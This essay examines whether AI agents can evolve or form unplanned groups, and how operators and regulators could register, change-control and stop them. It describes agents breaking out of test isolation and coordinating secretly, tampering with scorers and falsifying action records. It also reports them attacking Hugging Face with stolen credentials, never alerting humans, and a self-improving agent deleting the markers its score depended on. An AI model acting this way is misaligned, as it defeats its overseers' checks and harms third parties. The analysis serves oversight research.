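The best-known evidence that self-copying programs can develop traits nobody intended comes from Tierra, a virtual computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built and described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that did nothing except copy itself, and released it into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, enough for at most 750 such programs. Each program received slices of processor time and a block of memory that only it could alter. Small random flaws in the computer's operation produced changed copies. Ray set no goal and did not score the programs, so those that left the most copies became more common.

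Shorter programs took less time to copy, so the programs shrank as they evolved. In *Out of Control*, Ray recalls hoping that evolution might shorten the program by about five instructions, and finding after one night a program that could copy itself with only 22 instructions. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that others saved effort by running other programs' copying code. In Tierra's language, a program called a piece of code by describing a pattern, and the system searched in both directions for the nearest match, so a program that had lost its own copying code could use a neighbour's. These parasites did well while they had hosts around them, but they could not reproduce alone.

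Programs immune to the parasites appeared next, followed by hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites. Some later programs could reproduce only by cooperating with one another, and cheating programs then took advantage of them. Ray had not programmed any of these relationships.

Parasites also evolved in an artificial system with a different design from Tierra's. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started with a hand-designed replicator that copied others with a small chance of error. Short parasites appeared almost immediately, because they took less time to copy. In models of this kind, parasites drive the whole population to extinction unless barriers or distance separate them from some of the hosts. The replicators in this system then evolved a way to slow copying down, which reduced the parasites' speed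 advantage.

These experiments support the fourth premise well for populations where success depends only on copying. They are weaker evidence about commercial AI, because a product that does nothing for its users would usually lose them. Ray had also designed Tierra's language to tolerate random changes, whereas almost any such change breaks a program in ordinary machine code. He noted that the viruses and worms of the time could replicate but not evolve. He still kept his programs on a virtual computer, partly because evolving programs might have been hard to eradicate if they had spread to real machines.

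### Whether it matters that developers choose the parents

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but compare its development to domestication. Breeders choose which dogs have puppies, and dogs have become friendlier than wolves. Likewise, companies, regulators and customers want AI that is helpful and obedient. Boudry and Friederich expect serious danger only if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between a "breeder" scenario, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, where success depends only on how well a system spreads.

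Researchers disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard the Darwin Gödel Machine, an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves, as a step towards it. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring. This is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine but may not remain true of every such system. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that evolve in response to one another, describes a further stage in which the rules of evolution can also evolve.

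Another disagreement is about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like an ecosystem than a farm, because users, hobbyists and competitors all select for different things. Boudry answers that medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, and that varied human preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. If a criminal breeds an AI for fraud, the harm comes from the criminal's aims and not from blind selection. This is a fair point about the source of the harm, but anyone who relies on a group that such an AI can join is still at risk.

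Boudry also observes that decades of selecting chess programs for playing strength have not made them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so playing better gives it no new way to affect the people who run it. An agent that gets better at using computers may also get better at changing permissions or starting copies of itself. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about this link between ability and control.

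People can also select only for what they observe. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of revealing it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders also knew nothing about genetics for thousands of years.

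Harris finds that if deceiving human evaluators helps a system reproduce more than its real ability alone would, evolution will favour both ability and deception. Boudry doubts that this describes current models. A deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone, and when companies notice deceptive behaviour, they train it out of the next version. This is a good reason not to interpret every false statement by a model as a survival strategy. But training can remove only the deception that companies notice, so less noticeable deception may remain. Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance in a well-defined computing task instead of on human judgement. That should help if the system cannot tamper with the measurement. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did tamper with it, by removing the markers that its score depended on.

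Boudry argues persuasively against the claim that market competition alone will breed AI that seeks to dominate people, but his argument is less reassuring about dependability than it seems, because the fourth calculation applies equally well if a manager picks every parent. A company that copies whichever agents finish the most tasks will spread the variant that skips the check, even if no agent copies itself or pursues an aim of its own. Dog breeders who selected for flat faces likewise produced breathing problems that nobody wanted. Control over reproduction protects a population only from faults that the person in control can detect and is willing to select against.

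### Exact copies and the cost of computing

Another objection is that computers copy files exactly, so evolution has nothing to work with. Exact copying does prevent the accidental mutations that drove Tierra. But selection needs variation only at the start, and exact copying then makes it more effective. Without mutation, as Harris shows, the average reproductive success f̄ rises in every generation by

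Var(f) / f̄

until only the most successful of the original types is left. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem, after the statistician Ronald Fisher. A system that can copy itself exactly also has a way of meeting Harris's condition that every program be able to start a line of descendants like itself.

The objection is stronger as an argument that evolution will not invent anything new. That is mostly right for a traditional worm, but language-model agents can pass on edited instructions and notes. Prose is much less brittle than machine code, so an agent's instructions will usually still work after it changes a sentence, and the change is a deliberate attempt at improvement rather than a random one. Copying can also be inexact. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes small neural networks that had to learn to copy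 their own 100-bit description and whose copying errors became inherited changes. But the researchers designed the system to work that way, and an agent can copy a file perfectly with an ordinary copy command.

Computing also costs money, which limits how many agents there can be. This limit is a good answer to the first three calculations, since no population can keep growing by 10% a generation unless someone pays for it. It doesn't address the fourth, which is about the variant's share of the population. With a fixed budget for 1,000 agents, the variant would still grow from 10 agents to about 706, displacing agents of the safer kind. Scarcity can also intensify competition, as it did for memory and processor time in Tierra.

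The resources AI needs might still restrain it in a different way, by making it depend on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model of two populations. In the short run, helping people uses resources that an AI lineage could have put into reproduction. In the long run, it can benefit the lineage if people become better able to support AI systems. But a lineage that relies on human resources may gain no advantage from helping people, because lineages that contribute nothing may benefit just as much. People therefore have to direct their support towards the lineages that help them. In the model, even perfect targeting fails once AI systems can recover from setbacks well enough without people.

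### What nobody has yet observed

No one has established that AI agents in use are evolving on their own. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the evolvable AI paper acknowledges that people still maintain the systems, that open-ended self-improvement happens in sandboxes, and that the agents known at the time could not fully replicate themselves. The experiments on self-replication have since weakened the last caveat, but Müller and colleagues concede that the replication seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

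*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking whether a deployment contains a complete evolutionary loop. It lists five properties: agents can start new instances; changes to their prompts, memories or tools persist and pass on; something produces variation; something, such as ratings or survival, favours some variants; and agents can access an outside environment. Many agent systems plausibly have several of these already. But a deployment could have all five and still evolve little if the differences that agents inherit have little effect on which agents get copied.

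To show that evolution is happening, researchers would have to follow lines of descent and find that inherited differences affect how many successors each line leaves. The experiments so far are too short for this. The AI worm that Guan and colleagues released reached seven generations at most. In that time, a variant with the 20% advantage used in the fourth calculation would grow only from 1% of the population to about 3.5%, which is less than one agent among the twenty or so copies in an average run.

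## Groups that AI agents form among themselves

AI agents that can affect one another may end up in a group that nobody planned, even if they do not copy themselves or evolve. An operator who starts a thousand separate agents may believe there is no arrangement to assess even after the agents have begun to work together. The composition rules do not help then, because each starts from a list of members and the connections between them.

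### Conventions that nobody chose

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) provides some controlled evidence from a simple naming game. Two agents at a time were repeatedly drawn at random from a population, usually of 24, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a population. The populations still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly.

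Populations settled on some letters more often than chance would explain. In one version with only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, yet populations of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M. This preference came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

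Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. That is true of the usual test, in which the agent has no history. But the two percentages describe single agents, so a tester who supplied the right histories could find the bias without running a population. The number of possible histories makes this difficult, since five encounters can produce 4^5 = 1,024 histories with two letters and 100^5, or ten billion, with ten letters.

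The experimenters also added agents that always used the rival letter. The smallest group that overturned an established convention was one agent among 48 (2%), in a Llama 3 population. The largest group needed was 67%, in a Llama 2 population. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. Experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25%, but these results don't give operators a general figure for how many such agents a group can contain before its convention changes. The models are old, each population used only one model, and nothing depended on which letter won, so a convention about something that matters might be harder or easier to overturn.

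Conventions matter more in practice when agents share something they can use up. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had five agents fish a lake that held at most 100 tons of fish, where the fish left after each month's catch doubled. The agents could take ten tons each a month indefinitely, but at twelve tons each they would empty the lake in the third month. Even the best model sustained its shared resources in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did worse when the agents could not talk, so communication between agents is not in itself a defect.

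### Moltbook

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether agents formed a convention themselves or people formed it for them. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents are meant to post while people watch. Its agents soon appeared to have founded a religion. But the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of nearly 90 each, and that people could post as agents.

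Owners can also steer an agent through its instructions, so a striking post may be the owner's idea. It may also be the agent's imitation of science fiction in its training data. To show that the agents had formed a group of their own, an investigator would need each agent's instructions and a record of what it had read before it posted. Investigators had such records for a group that formed inside OpenAI in July 2026.

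### Twelve hundred agents that were meant to work alone

To test how well its models could attack software, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, break into a target program through one specified weakness, and retrieve a piece of data called a flag as proof. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

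The isolation failed at a service that the agents shared. Most agents would have had little reason to explore that service if their tasks had been possible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part the longer they were allowed to work, so a short test of the same agents could easily have missed the behaviour.

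The main board began on 8 July with an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841. After hours on its task, it concluded that the specified weakness could not yield the flag and left a request for ideas where other agents might find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. More agents joined as OpenAI started further batches on 10 and 11 July.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. However, they had inferred from the research paper describing the test that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents spent days on a problem that did not exist. Having so many agents did not correct the mistake. Nearly all of them were copies of one model and relied on the same paper,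 so agreement among a thousand of them was poor evidence that they were right.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks most of them were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. An AI classifier reviewed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, and it judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The motives overlap so much that the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

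### Roles, rules and changes of leadership

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of findings so that it could take over the research. The new agent reasoned that it should delegate instead of owning everything, and it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

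Agents worked on replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying the record of an agent's actions, and interfering with the scoring. They had some success with the first two, but not enough to achieve their purpose. When the attack on Hugging Face began, leadership changed again. The first agent to run its own commands on the company's machines became one of the main coordinators and assigned others to particular parts of the attack. Nobody had appointed these leaders. Agents seem to have followed whichever one had useful findings and enough budget left to act on them.

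Some assignments were likely to ruin an agent's chance of passing. For example, an agent might have to disable its own target to see what replaced it. Recruiters looked for volunteers among agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent agreed to such an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent had no score to lose and that the result could save hundreds. The first agent apparently gave in.

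The agents also developed rules for shared work. A file could have an owner, and an agent could place a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone or a "veto" meant to stop a plan. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. Another member had a replacement but hesitated because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. It looked up how long a colleague had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and acted. When the owner came back, it thanked the other agent for taking over.

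The rules often worked less well than this. Some agents ignored holds, and one accused an unknown colleague of recklessly overwriting its work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, a few began to sign their messages cryptographically. But only 429 of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages had signatures, and at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. These readers were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR found errors in their work, suspects that they made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was, and could not rule out deliberate deception. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents were trying to do.

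### Why doubts did not stop the attack

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Yet over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack. One gave its reasons in its notes: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The few that held back made little difference. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use stolen credentials. Neither choice stopped anyone else, because the attack only needed somebody to carry out each step. Suppose 99% of agents would refuse a particular step, and each of 700 agents decides independently. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

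1 − 0.99^700 ≈ 0.999

Once one agent had succeeded, it could post the result for all the others to use. Redundancy makes harmful projects dependable just as it does useful ones. Agents that discuss their decisions do not decide independently, and here the discussion mostly encouraged them to join.

In one case, a single agent's objection stopped the group. An agent had found a way to send email and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access, but it first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get around security, and the first agent complied. The objection worked because the proposer had asked and treated one refusal as binding. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes to a riskier proposal, got none and went ahead. A rule that treats silence as consent gives doubters little power,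 especially if they have no time to read the proposal.

None of the agents told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one, and some raised the problem with the message board instead, treating the board as the authority on its own conduct.

### Fault, error and failure

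Several faults had to combine: the test contained tasks that nobody could solve as intended, the environment did not fully separate its users, and the main model had a disposition that made both problems worse. That model, an internal research model, accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In rare cases during training, agents had improvised channels to collaborate when they had no official tool for it, and rewards had reinforced this. Serious cases of such communication became much more common during one training run.

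The faults had been producing errors for weeks. Agents in training runs first left notes for one another in May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Early in July, heavy traffic from the agents took down the shared service. OpenAI then fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the service from a clean copy, which erased the messages.

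This repair removed the error and one fault but left the others. The impossible tasks were still in the test, and the service had other weaknesses. The main model had also trained while the earlier boards existed, so wiping the messages could not undo what training had reinforced. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were communicating again.

From then on, the group's existence was an error in the test, because no such group was supposed to be possible. The test was meant to measure what one agent could do alone, so it failed once agents pooled their work, whether or not any of them managed to cheat. OpenAI found no effect on its products or customer data, so its commercial service did not fail.

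For Hugging Face, the agents were an external fault that became dangerous because the company's own systems had dormant faults they could exploit. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents on the board, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked the rest out on the 13th. OpenAI, the company responsible for the group, noticed suspicious activity only on the 19th and connected it to Hugging Face a day later. By the time OpenAI began to contain the group, it had existed for about eleven days.

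Even Hugging Face, the victim, had no clear idea how many agents there were. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that an employee who had worked on the company's investigation spoke of "the agent", in the singular. He thought it was cautiously mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". METR's count of about 700 agents came four weeks later.

### Swarm, tribe, single mind or copies

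"Swarm" became the usual name for the group. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* defines the term as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, which would make any team of agents a swarm. The name fits badly under the stricter criteria from robotics. The agents met some of these criteria, as they were numerous, mostly alike and without a permanent central controller. But each could do difficult work alone and read messages from anyone on the board, not just a few neighbours, and some agents gave orders to others.

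Michael Morris, who studies the psychology of groups, prefers to call the July group a tribe. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that human groups became powerful by first copying useful behaviour, then admiring and making sacrifices for shared ideals, and finally maintaining institutions that give a community continuity. He sees all of this in the July group's vetoes, risky experiments for the common good and signed messages.

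The handover of research, the appeal to precedent and the spread of personal mailboxes all support him. One agent invented a mailbox to cope with the crowded board, and hours later another agent examined a colleague's mailbox and copied the idea. But a different agent had independently set up a mailbox about five hours before the successful one, and nobody had used it. This parallel invention suggests that copies of one model also tend to solve the same problem in the same way, without any culture.

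Morris overstates some of the evidence. He writes that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, but in their records they wrote only about a "collective" and "peers". He compares their tampering with their records to communities managing their reputations, but in the cases that METR examined, agents tampered with their records to pass an automated test. Morris also considers swarms vulnerable because a few compromised members can lead the rest astray. Tribes can be vulnerable in the same way, since a single stubborn agent could overturn a shared convention in the naming game.

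David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, offered a different analogy for an AI swarm, the bee colony. He told CBS News that a colony has a hive mind, or "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". This fits the observation that agents often understood very cryptic messages immediately, possibly because they were instances of the same model working on similar tasks. However, parts of one mind should not need to ask what the others know, or to press a reluctant part to keep a promise. The July agents did both, and sometimes mistook one another's identities.

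The most ordinary explanation is that the agents were copies of a model trained to persist and collaborate, and that they met the same impossible tasks and had a shared place to write. One of the investigators gave a personal view of the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader commenting on a copy of that post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested an even simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating or hiding information became useful ways of doing so. This explains why agents joined but fits the sacrifices less well. Many of the volunteers thought they had already lost and so saw little to lose by helping, but at least one agreed to end its run with a very large budget left.

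These readings are partly compatible. Shared training may explain why the group formed so quickly, while roles and rules describe how it worked afterward. If a society needs roles and conventions that outlast its members and a regular response to breaches, the group was a short-lived and incomplete society. It had roles, and at least some conventions outlasted the agents that began them, but breaches often drew only a complaint.

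Experiments could separate the readings further.

| Experiment | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Stop the coordinators and leave the others running | A swarm should carry on much as before |
| Replace every agent but keep the board | In a tribe, newcomers should adopt the old rules |
| Add agents from another company's model | If they also join and make sacrifices, shared weights are not essential |
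| Remove the rewards for improvised collaboration and retrain the model | If training is the main cause, far fewer agents should join |
| Give agents on the board conflicting goals | A single mind should show little bargaining or rivalry |

Two of these happened in rough form. Activity fell sharply after the coordinators stopped on 12 July, which counts against the group being a leaderless swarm. However, many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment and the attack had yielded little of use, which could also explain the drop. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and began signing messages, which supports the claim that conventions outlasted their founders. METR did not study that period.

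The experiment on training may be the most informative but the hardest for outsiders to run. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR's own investigation did not cover that question, and METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it before the investigators arrived.

OpenAI's experiments show that an agent's surroundings also matter. In preliminary tests, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers use. That may not be enough for a large population. If 5% of agents would otherwise break out, a hundredfold reduction still leaves one in 2,000, or about ten among 20,000 agents, and the main board in July started with just one.

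### Coordination without self-replication

The July group grew because OpenAI started more agents and because agents that were already running found the board. Agents ran programs on other companies' machines, but neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent that installed a working copy of itself. When an agent gave its notes to another with the same task, the recipient was already running. The incident is therefore evidence about what many agents can do together, but it provides little evidence about whether they could keep a lineage going after their operator switched them off.

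By the criterion for AI agents used here, the agents self-evolved by acquiring credentials and computing resources that nobody had given them. They did not evolve by natural selection, because no inherited differences affected how many successors an agent left. Practices such as mailboxes spread by imitation, but the agents' weights, as far as either report shows, stayed the same throughout.

The closest thing to selection happened earlier, during training. Some agents got better scores by probing their environment in ways their developers had not intended. The training process rewarded them, and the behaviour became more common in later stages of the same model. OpenAI controlled every step, as a breeder does, but noticed what it was selecting for only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

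## Managing an arrangement whose members change and multiply

OpenAI could shut down the July group because it owned the agents and controlled the models behind them. Management is harder when members have different owners. Suppose three AI systems help move traffic through a city. The city's controller sets the lights at 500 junctions. A bus company's scheduler requests longer green lights when buses run late. A navigation firm's agent, which updates itself every night, recommends routes to drivers. If the streets jam one morning, somebody has to find out which member changed, decide what to switch off and settle who pays, but nobody has authority over all three.

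*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts arrangements by how much governance their members share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules in a shared environment, and none can act on the whole arrangement alone. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. These tiers roughly match Maier's directed, collaborative and virtual systems of systems. The traffic system is federated if its three owners have agreed on rules, and otherwise close to open. Reid and colleagues stress that the organisation deploying an agent loses more of the controls with each step from singular to open. This is useful for checking proposals, many of which need a manager with powers that exist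 only under singular governance.

### Membership

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes a register of agents as part of a controlled market where agents would hire one another. To enter the market, each agent would need an unforgeable cryptographic identifier, which a central directory would tie to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. The rule would also apply to agents that other agents create, so these too could be traced to a person or a company.

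Recording who owns which agent is close to ordinary practice inside one company, because administrators already issue accounts and keys to programs. Much less exists between companies. Shared standards such as the Agent2Agent protocol let agents from different makers exchange messages, but they don't provide a common record of ownership. Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes "traceable identity" in its ten principles for managing agents. Engineers still have to turn such principles into something that agents from two unrelated companies can check.

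A register of identifiers and owners would not help much when the navigation agent changes overnight, because its identifier and owner stay the same. Each entry also needs the current version of the model, instructions and tools, the time of the last change and, for a copy, its parent. Owners may resist publishing this because competitors could see how often they improve their product. As a compromise, they could publish only a checksum and a date, and let an investigator see the rest after an accident. The register also adds a shared cause of failure. If every agent has to consult it before accepting a message, an outage cuts all of them off from one another.

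A register omits agents that nobody registers. Agents that use stolen credentials are harder to notice, because they appear in the records under someone else's name. The July agents used stolen credentials on Hugging Face's machines, so in a log that recorded only the credential, their actions would have looked like those of Hugging Face's own staff or software.

A manager may also want to limit who can create successors. Suppose the navigation agent may start three helpers, each helper may start three more, and so on for four levels. The firm could then be running

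1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

agents. Allowing one more level raises the number to 364, so a small mistake in this setting matters a great deal. A budget is more forgiving. If the agent has 100 hours of computing a night and has to pay for its helpers out of that allowance, and they for theirs, the total stays at 100 hours however many agents there are. The supplier of the computing has to enforce the limit, because an agent that can edit its own program could remove it. Even then the budget caps only what the firm supplies. It does nothing about machines that agents obtain elsewhere, and an agent can do considerable harm with very little computing.

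Tomašev and colleagues suggest using the rate at which an agent creates others as an alarm that triggers quarantine and strict quotas. This should catch a sudden burst, but it could easily miss slow growth, such as the increase of only 10% a generation in stray copies in the calculations above.

### Change

The most cautious way to control changes is to approve each one before it takes effect, but this is hard to sustain if a member updates every night. If testing an update against the rest of the traffic system takes three days, the navigation firm has to update less often or always run a version that is three days old. Human reviewers are also likely to tire of approving 365 updates a year. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible party has the information, the authority and the time to stop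 an action before it does harm. An engineer who is asked at midnight to approve a change to millions of numbers has the authority to stop it, but probably not the information or the time.

The alternative is to approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to do this for medical devices since December 2022, through predetermined change control plans. Its December 2024 guidance for devices with AI asks manufacturers to describe the changes they plan, how they will develop and test them, and the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the approved changes without a new application. For example, a plan might let the maker of a heart monitor retrain it on data from new hospitals, as long as it still detects at least 95% of dangerous rhythms in a fixed test set.

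Similarly, the European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For high-risk systems that keep learning in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

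| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems, which include safety components in road traffic management |
| What the maker fixes in advance | Planned changes, test methods, and benefits and risks | Planned changes to the system and its performance |
| Who checks this | The FDA | For most listed uses, the provider itself; for many products, an outside body |
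| A change outside the plan | May need a new application | Needs a new assessment if it affects compliance or alters the purpose |

The European rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems because the "Omnibus", an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

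It's also doubtful that the rules would cover the navigation agent, which is the member that changes overnight. Because it only advises drivers, it probably doesn't count as a safety component, though the city's controller may well.

A deeper limitation is that both regimes assess one product at a time. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) compares the AI Act to bank regulation before the financial crisis, which examined individual banks rather than the financial system. The comparison fits the city, where three providers would each assess their own part, but it is a little unfair to the Act because one provider's "system" can contain many agents.

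An example with invented numbers shows what they could miss. The controller gives a road 0.8 seconds more green for every extra car a minute, and the navigation agent sends one extra car a minute for every extra second of green. The product of the two reactions is 0.8, so a chance surge in traffic halves in about three rounds of adjustment. On Monday night the agent learns to send 1.4 extra cars a minute for every extra second instead. The firm tests this change by replaying Monday's lights, and drivers arrive sooner. But when the lights react to the traffic, the product is 1.12 and a surge doubles in about six rounds. The main road then fills up, and the controller gives it green time taken from the side streets, where the buses are.

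Suppose regulators had instead approved a range for each member. The navigation agent may react with a strength of up to 1.2, which is safe while the controller stays at 0.8. But the city may also raise its controller's strength to 1.0. If both use their full range, the product is 1.2 and the loop is unstable, although neither owner has broken a rule. The owners therefore have to set their ranges together, for example with limits of 1.0 for the agent and 0.9 for the controller. This requires each owner to disclose how its system reacts, and it gives each a veto over improvements to the other's system.

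An easier rule to apply would let only one of the three change on any night. This would not prevent the jam, but the owners would know which one to check. The navigation firm would lose two thirds of its updates.

Neither regime was designed to control replication. A second unit of an approved device does not count as a change, so a rule about changes does not limit how many copies an agent makes of itself. The controls on membership have to set that limit.

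### Stopping

In an interview in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that to shut down a rogue agent, people would have to trace the harm to that agent, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and have a way to force the hardware off. The agent may be in a country where the authorities have no practical power, or it may run in more than one place.

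Stopping one agent may also leave the group running. Morris notes that swarms are hard to stop because they have no leader to remove. The July group did have leaders, but its members could replace them. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes agents in that group that set tripwires to observe a scorer they believed existed and passed the results to others, knowing that this could end their own runs. Shutting down such an agent does not undo its contribution, because the others already have its results.

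Delegated work can also outlast the agent that delegated it. If the city persuades the navigation firm to stop its agent on Tuesday, a helper that sends route advice to phones may keep following Monday night's instructions. Tomašev and colleagues want any mechanism for stopping an agent to keep track of every process the agent has started or handed to others. They also want a safe way to resume, in case the stop was a mistake.

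Sterritt (2025), in *Autonomic Systems*, recounts an older warning about stale instructions. The operators of a computer called omega.univ.edu retired it and moved its work to other machines. When they gave the name to a new computer some years later, it received email up to three years old that other machines had been holding. Michael Greenberg and colleagues imagined a mobile program carrying an upgrade being delayed in the same way. It would have valid credentials and do what its owner had once asked, but it could bring down a network by installing the long-outdated upgrade.

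Sterritt proposes apoptotic computing, named after the process by which cells destroy themselves unless they keep receiving signals to stay alive. An agent built this way self-destructs by default when those signals stop. Sterritt distinguishes this from a weaker version in which the agent self-destructs only on command. The command may never get through, and an adaptive robot could learn to ignore it. In a NASA concept for exploring space with a swarm of small craft, a "ruler" craft would stop sending the stay-alive signal to a worker that was disrupting the others, and another worker would take over its role.

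Simple forms of self-destruction are in everyday use, such as messages that disappear and rented programmes that delete themselves. Sterritt concedes that people will be slow to accept it in more important systems. Early on, a senior colleague warned him that building self-destruction into a system would make it very attractive to hackers, since anyone who can block the signal that keeps the system running can shut it down.

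The signal can be lost without an attack. Suppose each of the 500 junction controllers expects a signal every minute and 1% of signals, at random, fail to arrive. A controller that shuts down after one missed signal would do so about 14 times a day. One that waits for three misses in a row would shut down about once in 700 days, which still means about five shutdowns a week across the city. Waiting also gives a faulty controller three more minutes to do harm. If the transmitter itself fails for three minutes, all 500 controllers shut down together, and apoptosis has turned one small fault into a common-cause failure.

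So what a member does when it "ends" matters as much as when it ends. An agent that carries passwords can safely delete itself, whereas a set of traffic lights should fall back to a fixed timetable, which is slow but does not depend on any other member.

Sterritt designed the mechanism for members that do not rewrite it. A self-changing agent might, so it seems safer to put the check for the signal in the agent's surroundings than in its own program. For example, the firm's navigation agent could receive the city's traffic data under a permit that expires every ten minutes. If the permit were not renewed, the agent would keep running but could no longer see the lights or react to them. Each copy would need its own permit, because renewing a shared one would maintain access for every copy.

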